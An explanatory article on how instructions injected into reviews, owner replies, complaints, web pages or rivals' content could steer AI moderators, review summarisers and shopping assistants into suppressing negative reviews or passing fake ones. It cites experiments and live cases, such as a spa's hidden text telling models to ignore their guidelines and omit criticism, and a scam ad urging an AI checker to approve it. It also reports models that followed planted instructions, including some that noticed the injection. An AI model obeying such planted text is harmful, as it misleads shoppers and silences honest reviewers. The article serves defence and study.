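# How injected instructions can make AI moderators suppress negative reviews

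## What language models do on review platforms

Online review platforms publish customers' reviews of products and businesses, usually with a rating from one to five stars. Amazon, Google Maps, Yelp, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot are among the largest. Good ratings bring in customers, so some businesses buy positive reviews or try to get negative ones removed, and platforms have long used software to screen submissions. Some of that software now consists of large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to text. A *moderation model* is a language model that decides, or helps decide, whether a platform publishes a review or other post, removes it, ranks it lower or sends it to a person.

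Language models take instructions in ordinary prose. This makes them easy to use on reviews, but it also creates a weakness that keyword filters do not have, because a model can mistake a sentence in a review for one of its instructions. *Prompt injection* is text that a model should only process but treats as an instruction. If such text reaches a model that moderates or summarises reviews, it may change what other customers read. Whether it can do so depends on what the model receives at each step of handling a review and on who checks the output.

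### Screening a new review

Trustpilot's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the first step. In it, Grant Smith, the company's vice-president of technology, describes several checks that run at once on each submission. Software scans the text for policy breaches, applies rules about signs such as a suspicious location, and compares the review with hundreds of thousands of others from recent weeks and months to find patterns. The company says it uses large language models to find and remove fake reviews before publication. It also uses AI tools to label the examples it uses to build its other detection models, so a wrong label could in principle affect decisions on later reviews.

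Amazon says its language models check data beyond the review itself, including the reviewer's history, customers' reports of abuse and the seller's advertising spending, for anomalies that suggest somebody paid for the review. Amazon posts most reviews immediately, blocks those it is confident are fake, and sends doubtful ones to a human investigator.

Yelp (2024) described a simpler design. Its engineers fine-tuned an existing language model, meaning they trained it further for this task, on reviews that the company had already identified as inappropriate. The model labels each review as appropriate or inappropriate in real time. A separate program decides which reviews to recommend to readers. In its release about 2025, Yelp refers only to "AI" and does not say whether language models still do this work.

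Tripadvisor (2025) mentions automation and "technological analysis" in its moderation but does not mention language models. In *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, Samantaray (2026) writes that Google uses Gemini, its family of language models, to check edits to place names, but credits "advanced systems and expert analysts" with blocking reviews. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that Google would also use Gemini to spot fake five-star reviews by tracking reviews over time, even after posting.

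| Platform and year | Scale of removal | Language models in review screening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes blocked | Named by the company, for anomalies in data about reviews | Amazon |
| Google Maps, 2025 | 292 million blocked or removed; more than 1 billion published | Named by the company for place edits, by the trade press for reviews | Samantaray |
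| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million submitted; 7.3% rejected by software, 4.9% sent to moderators | Not named | Tripadvisor |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70.1 million submitted; 7.8 million removed, 91% of them automatically | Named by the company, before publication | Trustpilot |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million submitted; 11% removed by staff, 17% not recommended | Named in 2024; only "AI" for 2025 | Yelp |

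These figures count removals but don't show how many were correct. Trustpilot removed 7% of reviews in 2024 and 11% in 2025, a rise that could come from better detection, more fake reviews or more mistakes. The company calls all 7.8 million removed reviews "fake", but its chief executive describes the 11% as content that breaches the guidelines, which is a broader category. The companies' figures do show that software often acts without a person, removing about 7.1 million reviews from Trustpilot in a year and rejecting about 2.3 million on Tripadvisor.

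None of the five companies discloses the exact text its models receive. Judging by their descriptions, a model typically gets the platform's rules (unless it learned them in fine-tuning), the review, and perhaps some facts about the account. It then returns a label, a score or the name of the rule the review breaks.

Smith argues that AI presents Trustpilot with no significant risk, because the text of a review "is just a small part" of what the company examines. He was discussing AI-written fakes, but his argument partly applies to prompt injection. Text in a review cannot change the record of the device or location it came from, so injected instructions alone would be unlikely to get a crude fake past the other checks. Those checks seem to offer less protection to honest reviews. Rules against threats, abuse or promotional content apply to the words themselves, so a model's mistaken finding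 of a breach may be enough to get an honest review removed. This is an inference, because how Trustpilot combines its signals is not public.

### Complaints and appeals

Once a review is live, anyone who thinks it breaks the rules can report it. On Trustpilot, most reports come from the businesses under review, which flagged 601,000 reviews in 2024, while consumers flagged 92,000, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, a reprint of a company press release. The party that gains most from a removal supplies some of the text in the complaint queue, though many of the reports may well be right.

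Maj Santhakumar, who directs trust and safety operations at Trustpilot, says the staff who handle these reports "are guided by technology but ultimately make the decision". The company also reports that a new moderation tool cut the time a staff member spends on each review from seven minutes to under ten seconds, but it does not describe what the tool displays. Plausibly, a model receives the review, the relevant guideline and the complaint, and returns a suggested verdict with a short reason. If so, staff would have time to read the reason but hardly any to recheck the evidence, and they would miss verdicts that are wrong but not absurd.

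The other platforms say less about this step, and neither Yelp nor Amazon specifically says it uses language models to handle reports. Yelp removed more than 193,700 reported reviews in the United States in 2025, a quarter of them because they did not reflect a first-hand experience. Amazon states in *Behind the scenes* that it investigates every reported review and that only Amazon can suppress a review after it is posted.

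Reviewers can try to get a removed review restored, though their options are narrower. Google acknowledges in *Appeal Maps user-generated content policy enforcement actions* that "we sometimes make mistakes" and offers an appeal for certain kinds of removal. In most cases, it tells reviewers what it removed and why. But a rejected review may stay in the reviewer's own profile with a mark such as "Not posted", and a reviewer who overlooks the mark may never learn that nobody else can see the review, even where the law requires platforms to explain removals.

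### Summaries and shopping assistants

Once reviews pass moderation, other models summarise them in a paragraph at the top of the page. Trustpilot introduced AI summaries on company pages in 2025, and Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* describes generative AI that highlights product features and overall customer sentiment on product pages. Tripadvisor gave the most detail, in its answers to an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which? (2026). Its language models read a hotel's reviews from the previous twelve months and write a short overview of the most common themes, which the company refreshes every month.

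An AI summary can soften criticism with no attacker involved. The consumer group Which? compared Tripadvisor's overview of a resort in Cape Verde, which described its cleanliness as "spotless", with the reviews underneath. It counted 102 mentions of food poisoning. It also counted 32 one-star and two-star reviews posted between December 2025 and April 2026, 14 of which reported that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill. Google's overview of the same resort warned of outbreaks of illness. Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation, saying that every review remains readable and that its systems withhold the summary where travellers report a death, drugging or sexual assault. Nobody suggested that the hotel had planted instructions, so a glowing summary above bad reviews is not in itself evidence of tampering.

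Shopping assistants work from a smaller sample. Tripadvisor told Which? that its chat assistant, Ollie, draws on a selection of reviews "based on detail and recency" and matches them by language and context. The model then answers a customer's question using those few reviews. When asked about food poisoning at the Cape Verde resort, Ollie called it "quite unlikely". Tripadvisor described Ollie as a product in development and said the company was looking into cases where the reviews had not matched the hotel. Because the assistant uses so few reviews, each one influences an answer more than it would influence a summary of a year's reviews.

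Some of the AI assistants that read a platform's reviews belong to other companies. Trustpilot changed its site in 2025 so that AI agents could find its reviews more easily, and it reports that visits from AI search grew by 1,490% that year. Its chief product officer, Ciaran Dynes, says agents already read Trustpilot to judge whether a merchant is safe to buy from. Trustpilot can screen reviews before publishing them, but it does not write the outside models' instructions or safeguards.

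### How text becomes an instruction

Suppose a platform asks a model to sort reviews into food, service and price. One review complains about cold soup and ends by asking whoever sorts it to answer with the name of a fruit. The model should return "food". If it returns "mango" instead, it has followed an instruction in the text it was sorting, which is a harmless example of prompt injection.

Injected instructions can work because the platform's software joins its rules and the review into one text, called the *context*, which is all the model is given for that decision. The model breaks the context into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and computes its answer from the whole sequence. Unlike a well-built database, which keeps commands and data in separate channels, a language model receives both in one. Developers mark the boundaries and train models to give the platform's rules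 priority, but the model still has to work out from the words themselves which parts are instructions and which are content to moderate. Training makes it more likely to get this right but doesn't guarantee it.

A moderation decision is *steered* if the model, given the same rules and review, would have decided differently without the attacker's text. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one changed answer is weak evidence of steering. A fair test runs the model many times both with and without the attacker's text.

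A prompt injection is *direct* when the person using the model types the instruction, and *indirect* when the instruction is in content the model processes for someone else. Review platforms face mainly the indirect kind, since their models process text by strangers on behalf of the platform or a shopper. These strangers include business owners, who posted replies to more than 11 million reviews on Tripadvisor in 2024 and also write listings and complaints. The companies do not say which of these texts their models process in the same context as reviews.

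Language models can receive instructions that people don't see. A web page can contain text that matches its background, is too small to notice, sits outside the visible area, or appears only in the page's code. Text can also include characters that take up no space on the screen, and images can contain words too faint for a casual reader to notice. In each case, software that extracts the text passes it to the model along with everything else. Hiding instructions is easier on websites than in review forms, which usually accept plain text and so rule out most tricks of colour and layout. In one real case, a spa's website included a request for positive reviews only.

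### Who gains from which mistake

Human and machine moderators can make two kinds of error. A *wrong removal* takes down a review that follows the rules, and a *missed violation* leaves up one that breaks them. Attackers can use prompt injection to cause either error. *Smearing* means getting a model to judge acceptable content as a violation, and *whitewashing* means getting it to judge a violation as acceptable.

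*Suppression* refers to the result for readers, whether the platform removes a genuine negative review, ranks it lower, or omits or softens it in a summary. Smearing a negative review is one way to suppress it. A summary can suppress a review even when every moderation decision was correct, so removal counts cannot measure the whole problem.

| Review | Error an attacker wants | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
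| Genuine and negative | Wrong removal, by smearing | The business reviewed |
| Genuine and positive | Wrong removal, by smearing | A rival |
| Fake and positive | Missed violation, by whitewashing | The business reviewed and the seller of the review |
| Fake and negative | Missed violation, by whitewashing | A rival or an extortionist |

The motives for manipulating reviews are well documented. Google's *Transparency Report* lists businesses that offer customers incentives to remove or revise negative feedback. Walsh's undercover investigation for Which?, *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, found hundreds of businesses buying five-star reviews. Positive reviews from people with ties to the business made up 54% of the fraud that Tripadvisor found in 2024. Samantaray also describes scammers who post one-star reviews and then demand payment to take them down.

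Sellers of fake reviews, whom Amazon and other platforms call review brokers, have a steadier interest in whitewashing than any single client does. A broker works for many businesses at once, so a method that gets fake reviews past one platform's moderation model would help with every order.

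## How an instruction in one text can change the decision on another

A business can't edit the bad reviews that customers write about it. To get a moderation model to reject or ignore one, it has to put an instruction in some other text that the model reads while handling the review.

An instruction in one text can change the decision on another when software places both in the same context. Yue and Yao (2025) demonstrated this in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, using questions instead of reviews. They put five questions into one prompt, a way to reduce computing costs, and attached to one of them an instruction about how to answer all five. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 92.0% of a set of maths problems without the attack and 24.6% with instructions that interfered with its reasoning. None of the seven models they tested refused a tampered prompt or warned about it. Some newer models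 resist such instructions more often, but they have the same underlying weakness because they still process everything in one context.

When one model summarizes a complaint and a second model decides from the summary, an instruction in the complaint can also carry over into the summary and affect the decision. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends limiting what the first model can pass on, for instance to a number or a yes or no.

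An instruction could reach a decision about somebody else's review by five routes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Where the instruction sits | Who can write there | What it could change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted review | Anyone who can post a review | Summaries, recommendations, verdicts on reviews in the same batch | Experiments on recommendations; reasoning for the rest |
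| The owner's reply or listing | The business | The verdict on a review, a summary, a ranking | Experiments on listings; reasoning for replies |
| A complaint or appeal | Mostly businesses; reviewers in appeals | Removal or restoration of a review | Experiments with false complaints; reasoning for review platforms |
| A web page | The site's owner, sometimes its visitors | What an AI assistant tells a shopper | Observation of live websites; experiments |
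| A rival's content | A competitor who can post there | How a model or platform treats the rival | Experiments on the side effect; reasoning for its deliberate use |

### A planted review

Anyone whose review gets past screening can use this route, including an owner with a fake account or a broker working for an owner. Amazon limits this somewhat by using only reviews from verified purchases in its AI-written highlights, according to a company statement quoted in Value Added Resource's *Amazon AI Reviews Promised Better Buyer Experience, Sellers Say It Hurts Business*. For a cheap product, meeting that requirement may cost little more than the price of one item.

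A planted review can look like ordinary praise with one sentence meant for the model. When a model summarizes it along with genuine reviews, that sentence may lead the model to leave out the complaints. If a platform saves money by having a model judge many new reviews in one prompt, the sentence may also change the verdicts on the others. The large platforms don't say whether they do this.

An attacker needs little knowledge of the system. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker who could post reviews and knew what kind of service the target business sold, but had no access to the model, its instructions or the software that selects text for it. The researchers gave models a page of reviews and listings for each of ten kinds of travel service, such as diving centres and taxi drivers, and asked for recommendations in 500 differently worded requests. The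 attacker had written a quarter of the reviews on each page. When those reviews contained instructions, the models recommended the attacker's fictitious business 66.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% on clean pages. Planted reviews can therefore decide which of several competing businesses a model recommends. But the attacker's share of each page was much larger than one review among hundreds, and choosing a business is a different task from moderating a review.

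Injection detectors can block some of these attacks. Two detectors in commercial use flagged 46% and 84% of the instructions in the experiment. Zendel and colleagues also planted reviews that contained no instruction, only an invented safety hazard at the competing businesses. These worked almost as often (60.4%), and the detectors flagged at most 22% of them. They are fake reviews rather than prompt injections, so a platform that screens only for instructions would need another way to catch them.

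The attack also fails if the planted text never reaches the model. Many assistants first run a search and read only what it returns. When Zendel and colleagues added a search step, the attack's success rate ranged from 1% to 57%, depending on the search method and the number of pages it returned. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes a widely used test protocol that shows the model all candidate products at once. Results from that protocol probably overstate how well the attack works against assistants that search first.

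### The owner's reply or listing

A business writes its replies and listings openly, so it needs no fake account. A platform has good reasons to show these texts to a moderation model. A reply may contain evidence, for example that the reviewer confused two restaurants, and a listing helps the model recognise a review of the wrong product. But an instruction in either text could influence the model's verdict on the review or the tone of a summary.

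Researchers have tested listings more than replies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, had AI agents shop on a working test copy of an online store. They limited the attacker to text that ordinary users and sellers can change, namely reviews, ratings and the seller's product information. The attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent and the model behind it. These figures pool all these kinds of text, so they don't show how much a listing achieves alone. *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for how product text affects AI rankings, includes an attack that rewrites a product description to contain directions to the ranking model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss but do not test a hotel description that tells a booking assistant to choose that hotel. The idea that a reply could get the review above it removed also rests on reasoning rather than tests.

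The business would have to know, or guess, that the model sees its text. It could easily test this by changing its listing and checking whether the summary changes at the next update. The platform can prevent the attack by leaving replies and listings out of the context, but it would lose the evidence in them. Another obstacle is that a reply appears under the business's name, where any customer can read it. Invisible characters would hide the instruction from customers, but software can remove them before the model reads the text.

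### The complaint or appeal

A model that helps handle complaints probably reads each one together with the disputed review. Businesses file most complaints on Trustpilot, while reviewers write the appeals, and the public normally sees neither. An instruction in a complaint could lead the model to recommend removing an honest review, and one in an appeal could lead it to recommend restoring a fake one. Whoever writes the instruction needs to know the platform's published rules and guess that a model is used in the decision.

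A complaint is meant to persuade, which makes an injected instruction hard to separate from a legitimate argument. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the general problem, in which the attacker wants the model to do nearly the same task the user gave it. The attacker then needs only false information, not an instruction. In their experiment, a model answered questions from a set of documents, some containing planted falsehoods. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, and between 44% and 82% of the time with seven of the eight defences they tried. The eighth cut success to 1% but left the model unable to answer ordinary questions.

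A false complaint about a review is similar to an injected instruction, but it contains no command to detect. If a restaurant falsely claims that the reviewer is a former employee, the model has to check whether the claim is true. Researchers have run experiments with false complaints, but the idea that a complaint can steer the models on a real review platform is still an inference.

A platform can limit this route by having complainants choose a reason from a menu, so that the model never receives their own words. It can also have the model judge the review against the rules before receiving the complaint. This is difficult for some rules, since the text of a review may not show whether the writer was ever a customer. Having staff make the decisions also helps, provided they have enough time to look beyond the model's suggestion.

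### A web page that an assistant reads

AI assistants that search the web read pages that no review platform has screened. Site owners can write anything on their pages, and visitors can add text where comments are allowed. An instruction in that text may change how the assistant describes reviews to a shopper, even though the reviews all stay in place.

In December 2024 the British newspaper the Guardian tested ChatGPT Search, an OpenAI service that answers questions from web pages. It built a fake website that looked like a page of product reviews and asked ChatGPT about a camera. Search Engine Journal reported that when hidden text on the page told ChatGPT to return a favourable review, the answer was always entirely positive, even if the page also contained negative reviews. Hidden praise without an instruction also produced positive answers. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites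 can poison ChatGPT Search*, a company could use the method to have negative reviews left out.

In that test, the instruction and the reviews were on the same page. An assistant that reads a company's own site together with its page on a review platform would also have both texts in one context, so the same thing could happen there, although this is an inference. The attacker needs to know only that assistants will find the page. The attempt fails if the assistant picks other sources, discards text hidden from visitors, or ignores the instruction. Most assistants seem to ignore it. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one of the twelve obeyed and three warned the user.

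Microsoft (2026) observed a variant on live websites in which the two texts don't have to be in the same place. The sites contained links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt telling it to store something in its memory. The stored text can then affect conversations after the user has left the site. A shopper who clicked such a link in March could get a slanted account of a company's reviews in June.

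### An instruction planted to harm a rival

An attacker may also want the model to notice the instruction. If a platform penalises content that tries to manipulate its models, a competitor can plant a manipulative instruction in a rival's content to get that content penalised. The competitor needs somewhere to write it, such as the rival's review page or the comments under an article about the rival's products.

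One experiment makes it plausible that an instruction in one text could change an AI moderator's decision on another. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) hid an instruction promoting a brand of earbuds in one of 40 documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then recommended the brand in 8% of trials, down from 54%, while OpenAI's models recommended it more. Paeng describes a rival deliberately using this effect against a brand only as a technical possibility.

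Search engines could be used in the same way. Google counts attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results as spam, and content that breaks its spam policies can lose its place in those results. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google clarified this on May 15, 2026 without adding new rules. If Google doesn't distinguish a site's own text from its visitors' comments, a competitor might get a whole page penalised by posting a crude instruction in a rival's comment section. This is also an inference, with no known case.

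A business could use the same trick against a critic. If the platform's injection detector screens a review and the owner's reply as a single text, the owner could put an obvious instruction in the reply, and the detector might flag and hide both. This would work only if the platform's software did not distinguish between the two authors.

The attacker has to know more for this route than for the others, because the result depends on how a particular model or detector reacts. An attacker who plants an instruction in a rival's content and misjudges that reaction may raise the rival's ranking, as happened with the OpenAI models. The attack also fails if the defence removes only the injected sentence, or if the penalty goes to the account that posted it.

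### One planted review among 200

The effect of a single planted review depends heavily on how many reviews the model reads at once. Suppose a product has 200 reviews, 60 of them negative, and one of the other 140 is planted and tells the model to disregard criticism. The calculation assumes that the model obeys completely, that the instruction affects only reviews in the same context, and that the platform then counts whatever the model has kept. The second row also assumes that the affected batch contains six negative reviews, the average for a batch of 20.

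| How the model reads the reviews | Negative reviews dropped | Reviews left | Negative reviews left | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 together | 60 | 140 | 0 | 0% |
| In ten batches of 20 | 6 | 194 | 54 | 27.8% |
| One at a time | 0 | 200 | 60 | 30% |

When the model reads all the reviews together, one planted sentence removes all criticism from the result. When it reads them in batches, the damage is limited to a tenth of the reviews, and a reader would hardly notice the difference between 27.8% and 30%. When it reads each review alone, the planted sentence can distort only the result for the review that contains it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this last design for summaries of product reviews, with the model sorting each review into fixed categories and ordinary software adding up the results. How well this works as a defence depends on how strictly the platform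 limits the model's output.

An attacker can partly make up for batching by planting more reviews. Ten planted reviews, scattered at random, would reach between six and seven of the ten batches on average. If they reached seven, and the moderator removed all six negative reviews in each, 18 of the remaining 158 reviews would be negative, or 11.4%. That is a large distortion, but a platform can spot ten similar reviews more easily than one.

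Larger batches don't seem to weaken the instruction's effect. Yue and Yao doubled their batches from five questions to ten and found little change for most models. The instruction's position mattered more. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the success rate differed by up to 27% between an instruction at the start of the input and one in the middle. If a platform feeds reviews to the model with the newest first, an attacker could get the best position by posting last.

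Models often do not follow injected instructions, and compliance varies with the model and the task. Geng and colleagues placed instructions in short passages that models had to answer questions about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the injected task in 31% of cases, GPT-5 in 70% and GPT-4o in 92%. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tested AI agents on longer tasks, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed visible planted content in only 12.9% and 12.0% of the runs examined.

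At a compliance rate of 12%, a model that either obeys or ignores the planted review will drop all the criticism from about one in eight summaries of the 200 reviews and none from the rest. Regular updates give the attacker more chances. Tripadvisor, for example, rewrites its overviews every month from the past year's reviews, so a planted review there would go through the model about twelve times. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one steered overview would be 78%. But most of the text stays the same from month to month, so the runs would probably have similar results, and the real chance would be between 12% and 78%.

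### Removal and omission

Suppression can be visible or quiet. Removing a negative review is visible because it takes the review off the page and out of the count, and may change the star rating. The reviewer may get a notice or see that the review is no longer public, and on some platforms can appeal. Removal also requires a decision about a specific review, which investigators can look for.

When a summary leaves out criticism, every review stays on the page and the rating doesn't change. The platform has made no decision about any particular review, so it has nobody to notify and nothing to reverse on appeal. Even businesses, which have a strong interest in how summaries describe them, have trouble getting errors fixed. Sellers quoted by Value Added Resource said that Amazon's summaries misrepresented their products and that the company would not help correct them. A customer whose complaint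 is missing from a summary has less reason than a seller to check it, and no obvious place to report the omission.

A softened summary is weak evidence of tampering, as Tripadvisor's overview of the Cape Verde resort showed, because such shifts are common even with no attacker involved. TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds* reports that AI summaries of product reviews changed the sentiment of the originals in 26.5% of cases.

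An attack can succeed without making the software behave oddly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded in about half of all runs but disrupted the shopper's task in fewer than one in five. Checking only whether the agent had finished its task would have missed many successful attacks. Similarly, a fluent summary of a hotel's reviews looks complete even if it leaves out a report of food poisoning.

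Quietly slanting a model's output may also be easier than making it refuse a task. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in the middle of a document and asked seven AI services to summarise it. An instruction to refuse the task worked on three services, and one to describe the document as outdated and mostly useless worked on five. The test was small, and no attempt worked on ChatGPT or Claude. The instruction was also inside the document it misrepresented, whereas a business would be trying to change what a model writes about other people's reviews.

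Some platforms might respond by having the model cite reviews for each statement in a summary, so that readers can check it. But as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note about product recommendations, citations may not explain why something was left out. If a planted review has led the model to ignore 60 complaints, the summary can still cite a genuine review for every statement it makes.

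## What has been found on live websites

Researchers who scanned the public web confirmed thousands of instructions to AI models on live websites. Several hundred of these are demands for a positive review. One scam advertisement contained instructions for an AI system that checks advertisements, a job much like moderating reviews.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an injected instruction in a customer review on a named platform, or a case in which one changed a deployed moderation model's decision. The evidence from live websites consists almost entirely of attempts, so it shows what people try but reveals little about what works.

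### Businesses that ask models for praise

The example closest to a review comes from the website of a spa in Costa Rica. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, described text on the site that visitors could not see because it was tiny and the same color as the background. The text instructed any model reading the page to ignore its earlier guidelines and endorse the spa over its competitors, leaving out negative or balanced assessments.

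Unit 42 found this text on the spa's own site but did not report that any AI assistant had followed it. The text could not change the spa's reviews on Tripadvisor or Google Maps, though it might influence an assistant that reads the site, much as in the Guardian's test.

Other sites contain similar requests. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials that quote these phrases. The researchers checked every match and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

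Most of the injections had nothing to do with reputation. The largest group, 8,894 injections, tried to disrupt AI systems, typically by telling them to return random numbers or nonsense. Other site owners wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their content, or to expose automated visitors. The researchers counted 1,521 injections that tried to manipulate reputation, on 139 hosts (roughly, websites). Of these, 1,040 promoted content or a product, 502 demanded a positive review, and some did both.

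The 502 demands were spread over 85 hosts, so the spa was not an isolated case. Not all of the demands concern businesses that customers review. One is for a positive review of an Excel tutorial, and some of the wording matches the hidden prompts that authors put into scientific papers.

Businesses don't need much skill to do this. In a 2026 post on its security blog, Google described websites with instructions to promote one business over others, including an elaborate set that seemed to come from an automated tool for improving search rankings. Microsoft found links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant a preference in an assistant's memory, and traced them to free software, including website plugins. Over 60 days, it found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in 14 industries.

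Most of the prompts Microsoft published ask an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive ones load marketing copy into its memory. None tells the assistant to hide criticism, but both kinds could bias a later answer about the company's reviews. Microsoft did not test this. The user's click submits the prompt, so the assistant receives it as if the user had typed it. A defence that looks for instructions inside web pages would therefore probably miss it. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier.

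The practice was already in use by 2024, when Securelist, a research site run by the security company Kaspersky, described a software product's page that contained instructions for search chatbots to recommend the product enthusiastically.

### A scam advertisement with instructions for an AI checker

In December 2025, Unit 42 also reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 injection attempts, which told an AI system reviewing advertisements to approve the page. Some of the text claimed that a compliance team had already validated it. A reviewer that applied its rules properly would have rejected the page as a scam.

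The 24 attempts made much the same demand and differed mainly in how they were hidden. Some were invisible to visitors, others were encoded in a form that a model might decode, and a few appeared only after the page had loaded. The attacker had labelled these layers in the page's code, which suggests they were working through a list of known tricks. Repeating the demand helps the attacker because a single attempt that gets past a filter may be enough.

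Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in its heading, but says it knows of no confirmed instance of such an attack succeeding against an advertisement checker in use. At least two later accounts took "bypass" literally and misreported what Unit 42 found. AI Productivity described the case as the first documented one in which prompt injection had defeated a commercial AI system, and SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild* stated that the page had manipulated an AI reviewer into approving the advertisement.

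Unit 42 ranks injections on a scale of severity, according to what the attacker is trying to achieve.

| Severity | What the attacker wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A prank, or protection from automated copying | Nonsense output |
| Medium | A biased answer, outside financial matters | Only positive reviews of a business; a glowing verdict on a job applicant |
| High | Money, or a way to deliver a scam | Approval of a fraudulent page by an AI moderator; payments nobody authorised |
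| Critical | Damage to systems or exposure of private data | Deleted databases; leaked contact lists |

The scale measures how much harm an attack would do if it worked. It doesn't measure the chance of success, because Unit 42 had little information about which methods succeed. Getting a fake review past a moderation model would rate as high, while suppressing honest criticism would rate as medium. That ranking is debatable, since businesses want good reviews largely because they bring in money.

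Attempts to get past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the intents that Unit 42 observed, behind nonsense output (28.6%) and data destruction (14.2%). Unit 42 did not publish the total or say whether it counted pages or individual injections. If it counted injections, the page with 24 attempts could account for much of the 9.5%. Khodayari and colleagues do not list moderation among the objectives they found. The true share could therefore be far from 9.5%.

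An advertisement checker and a review moderator both judge text from someone with a stake in the decision. Most of the methods used to hide instructions in the advertisement would not get through a review form, but a false claim of prior approval would.

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes code that customers submitted to run on the company's network. The code contained notes assuring Cloudflare's AI reviewers that it was harmless, but the company's researchers caught it.

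### Who wrote the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 12,075 injections they found in Common Crawl by who wrote them. This is a useful clue because a review platform's moderation model normally reads only what people write on the platform.

| Who wrote it | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Third parties posting content such as job advertisements and marketplace listings | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
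| Users, in comments on forums, blogs and social media | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

Customer reviews would belong in the last row, but the researchers do not report finding any. The 220 cases also cover every purpose, including pranks and attempts to expose bots. If users had the same mix of aims as everyone else, about 22 of the 220 would concern reputation.

The second row is relevant to the route through listings, but it is unclear how many of the 2,124 aimed to affect reviews. Some instructions have other purposes. Employers, for instance, put them in job advertisements to expose applicants who let an AI system write their applications.

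Site operators can also plant text in places that reviewers can't. About half of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Only someone who controls the server can write them. In total, 87% of the injections were invisible to visitors. Visible text made up a much larger share of Unit 42's sample (37.8%), and it is closer to what a reviewer could post.

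Popular sites generally had fewer injections than obscure ones. Shopping and job sites were among the exceptions, with raised rates even in some of the higher popularity ranks. Khodayari and colleagues suggest money is the likely reason.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They drew 100 different prompts from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each one. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

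| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Trial failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Plain text was the riskiest format. According to the researchers, this is because removing the code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so a planted command looks like ordinary content. Small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), were the most susceptible. They complied in 8.0% of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

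Compliance rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because many of these long pages exceeded what a model could take in, so it never produced a usable answer. The browser snapshot is a fairer comparison with plain text because few of those trials failed, and its compliance rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate. Keeping a page's structure seems to reduce compliance, although a snapshot may also have left out some of the hidden text.

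Plain text is the closest of the four formats to a review. A platform can mark where a review begins and ends, but it can't restore structure the review never had. Sites that screen tens of millions of reviews a year also have a financial reason to use small models, which were the weakest in these trials.

The 8% would not carry over directly to a review platform. Many instructions in the collection are for something absurd, such as random numbers, which is easy to recognize as out of place in a summary. A request to play down complaints about slow service would be harder to spot. The instructions on live websites were also mostly copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them, and the people who planted them had probably not adapted them to any particular model. The planted reviews that Zendel and colleagues wrote for a specific purpose worked far more often, though on a different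 task. A business that tested its wording could presumably succeed more often than someone planting an instruction as a prank.

The two proprietary models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their trials, and the small models did so in 4.8% of theirs. But in six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. A moderation model might mention an instruction in its explanation and still return the verdict the attacker wanted, so a platform that acts only on the verdict would miss the warning.

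The only task in all of these trials was summarising a web page. None of them involved approving or rejecting anything, and none mixed planted text with other people's reviews.

### Whether attempts are increasing

Of these sources, only Google repeated a broad scan to measure change over time. It searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for known phrases. Its Gemini model then classified the matches, and people checked the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of cases classified as malicious rose by 32%.

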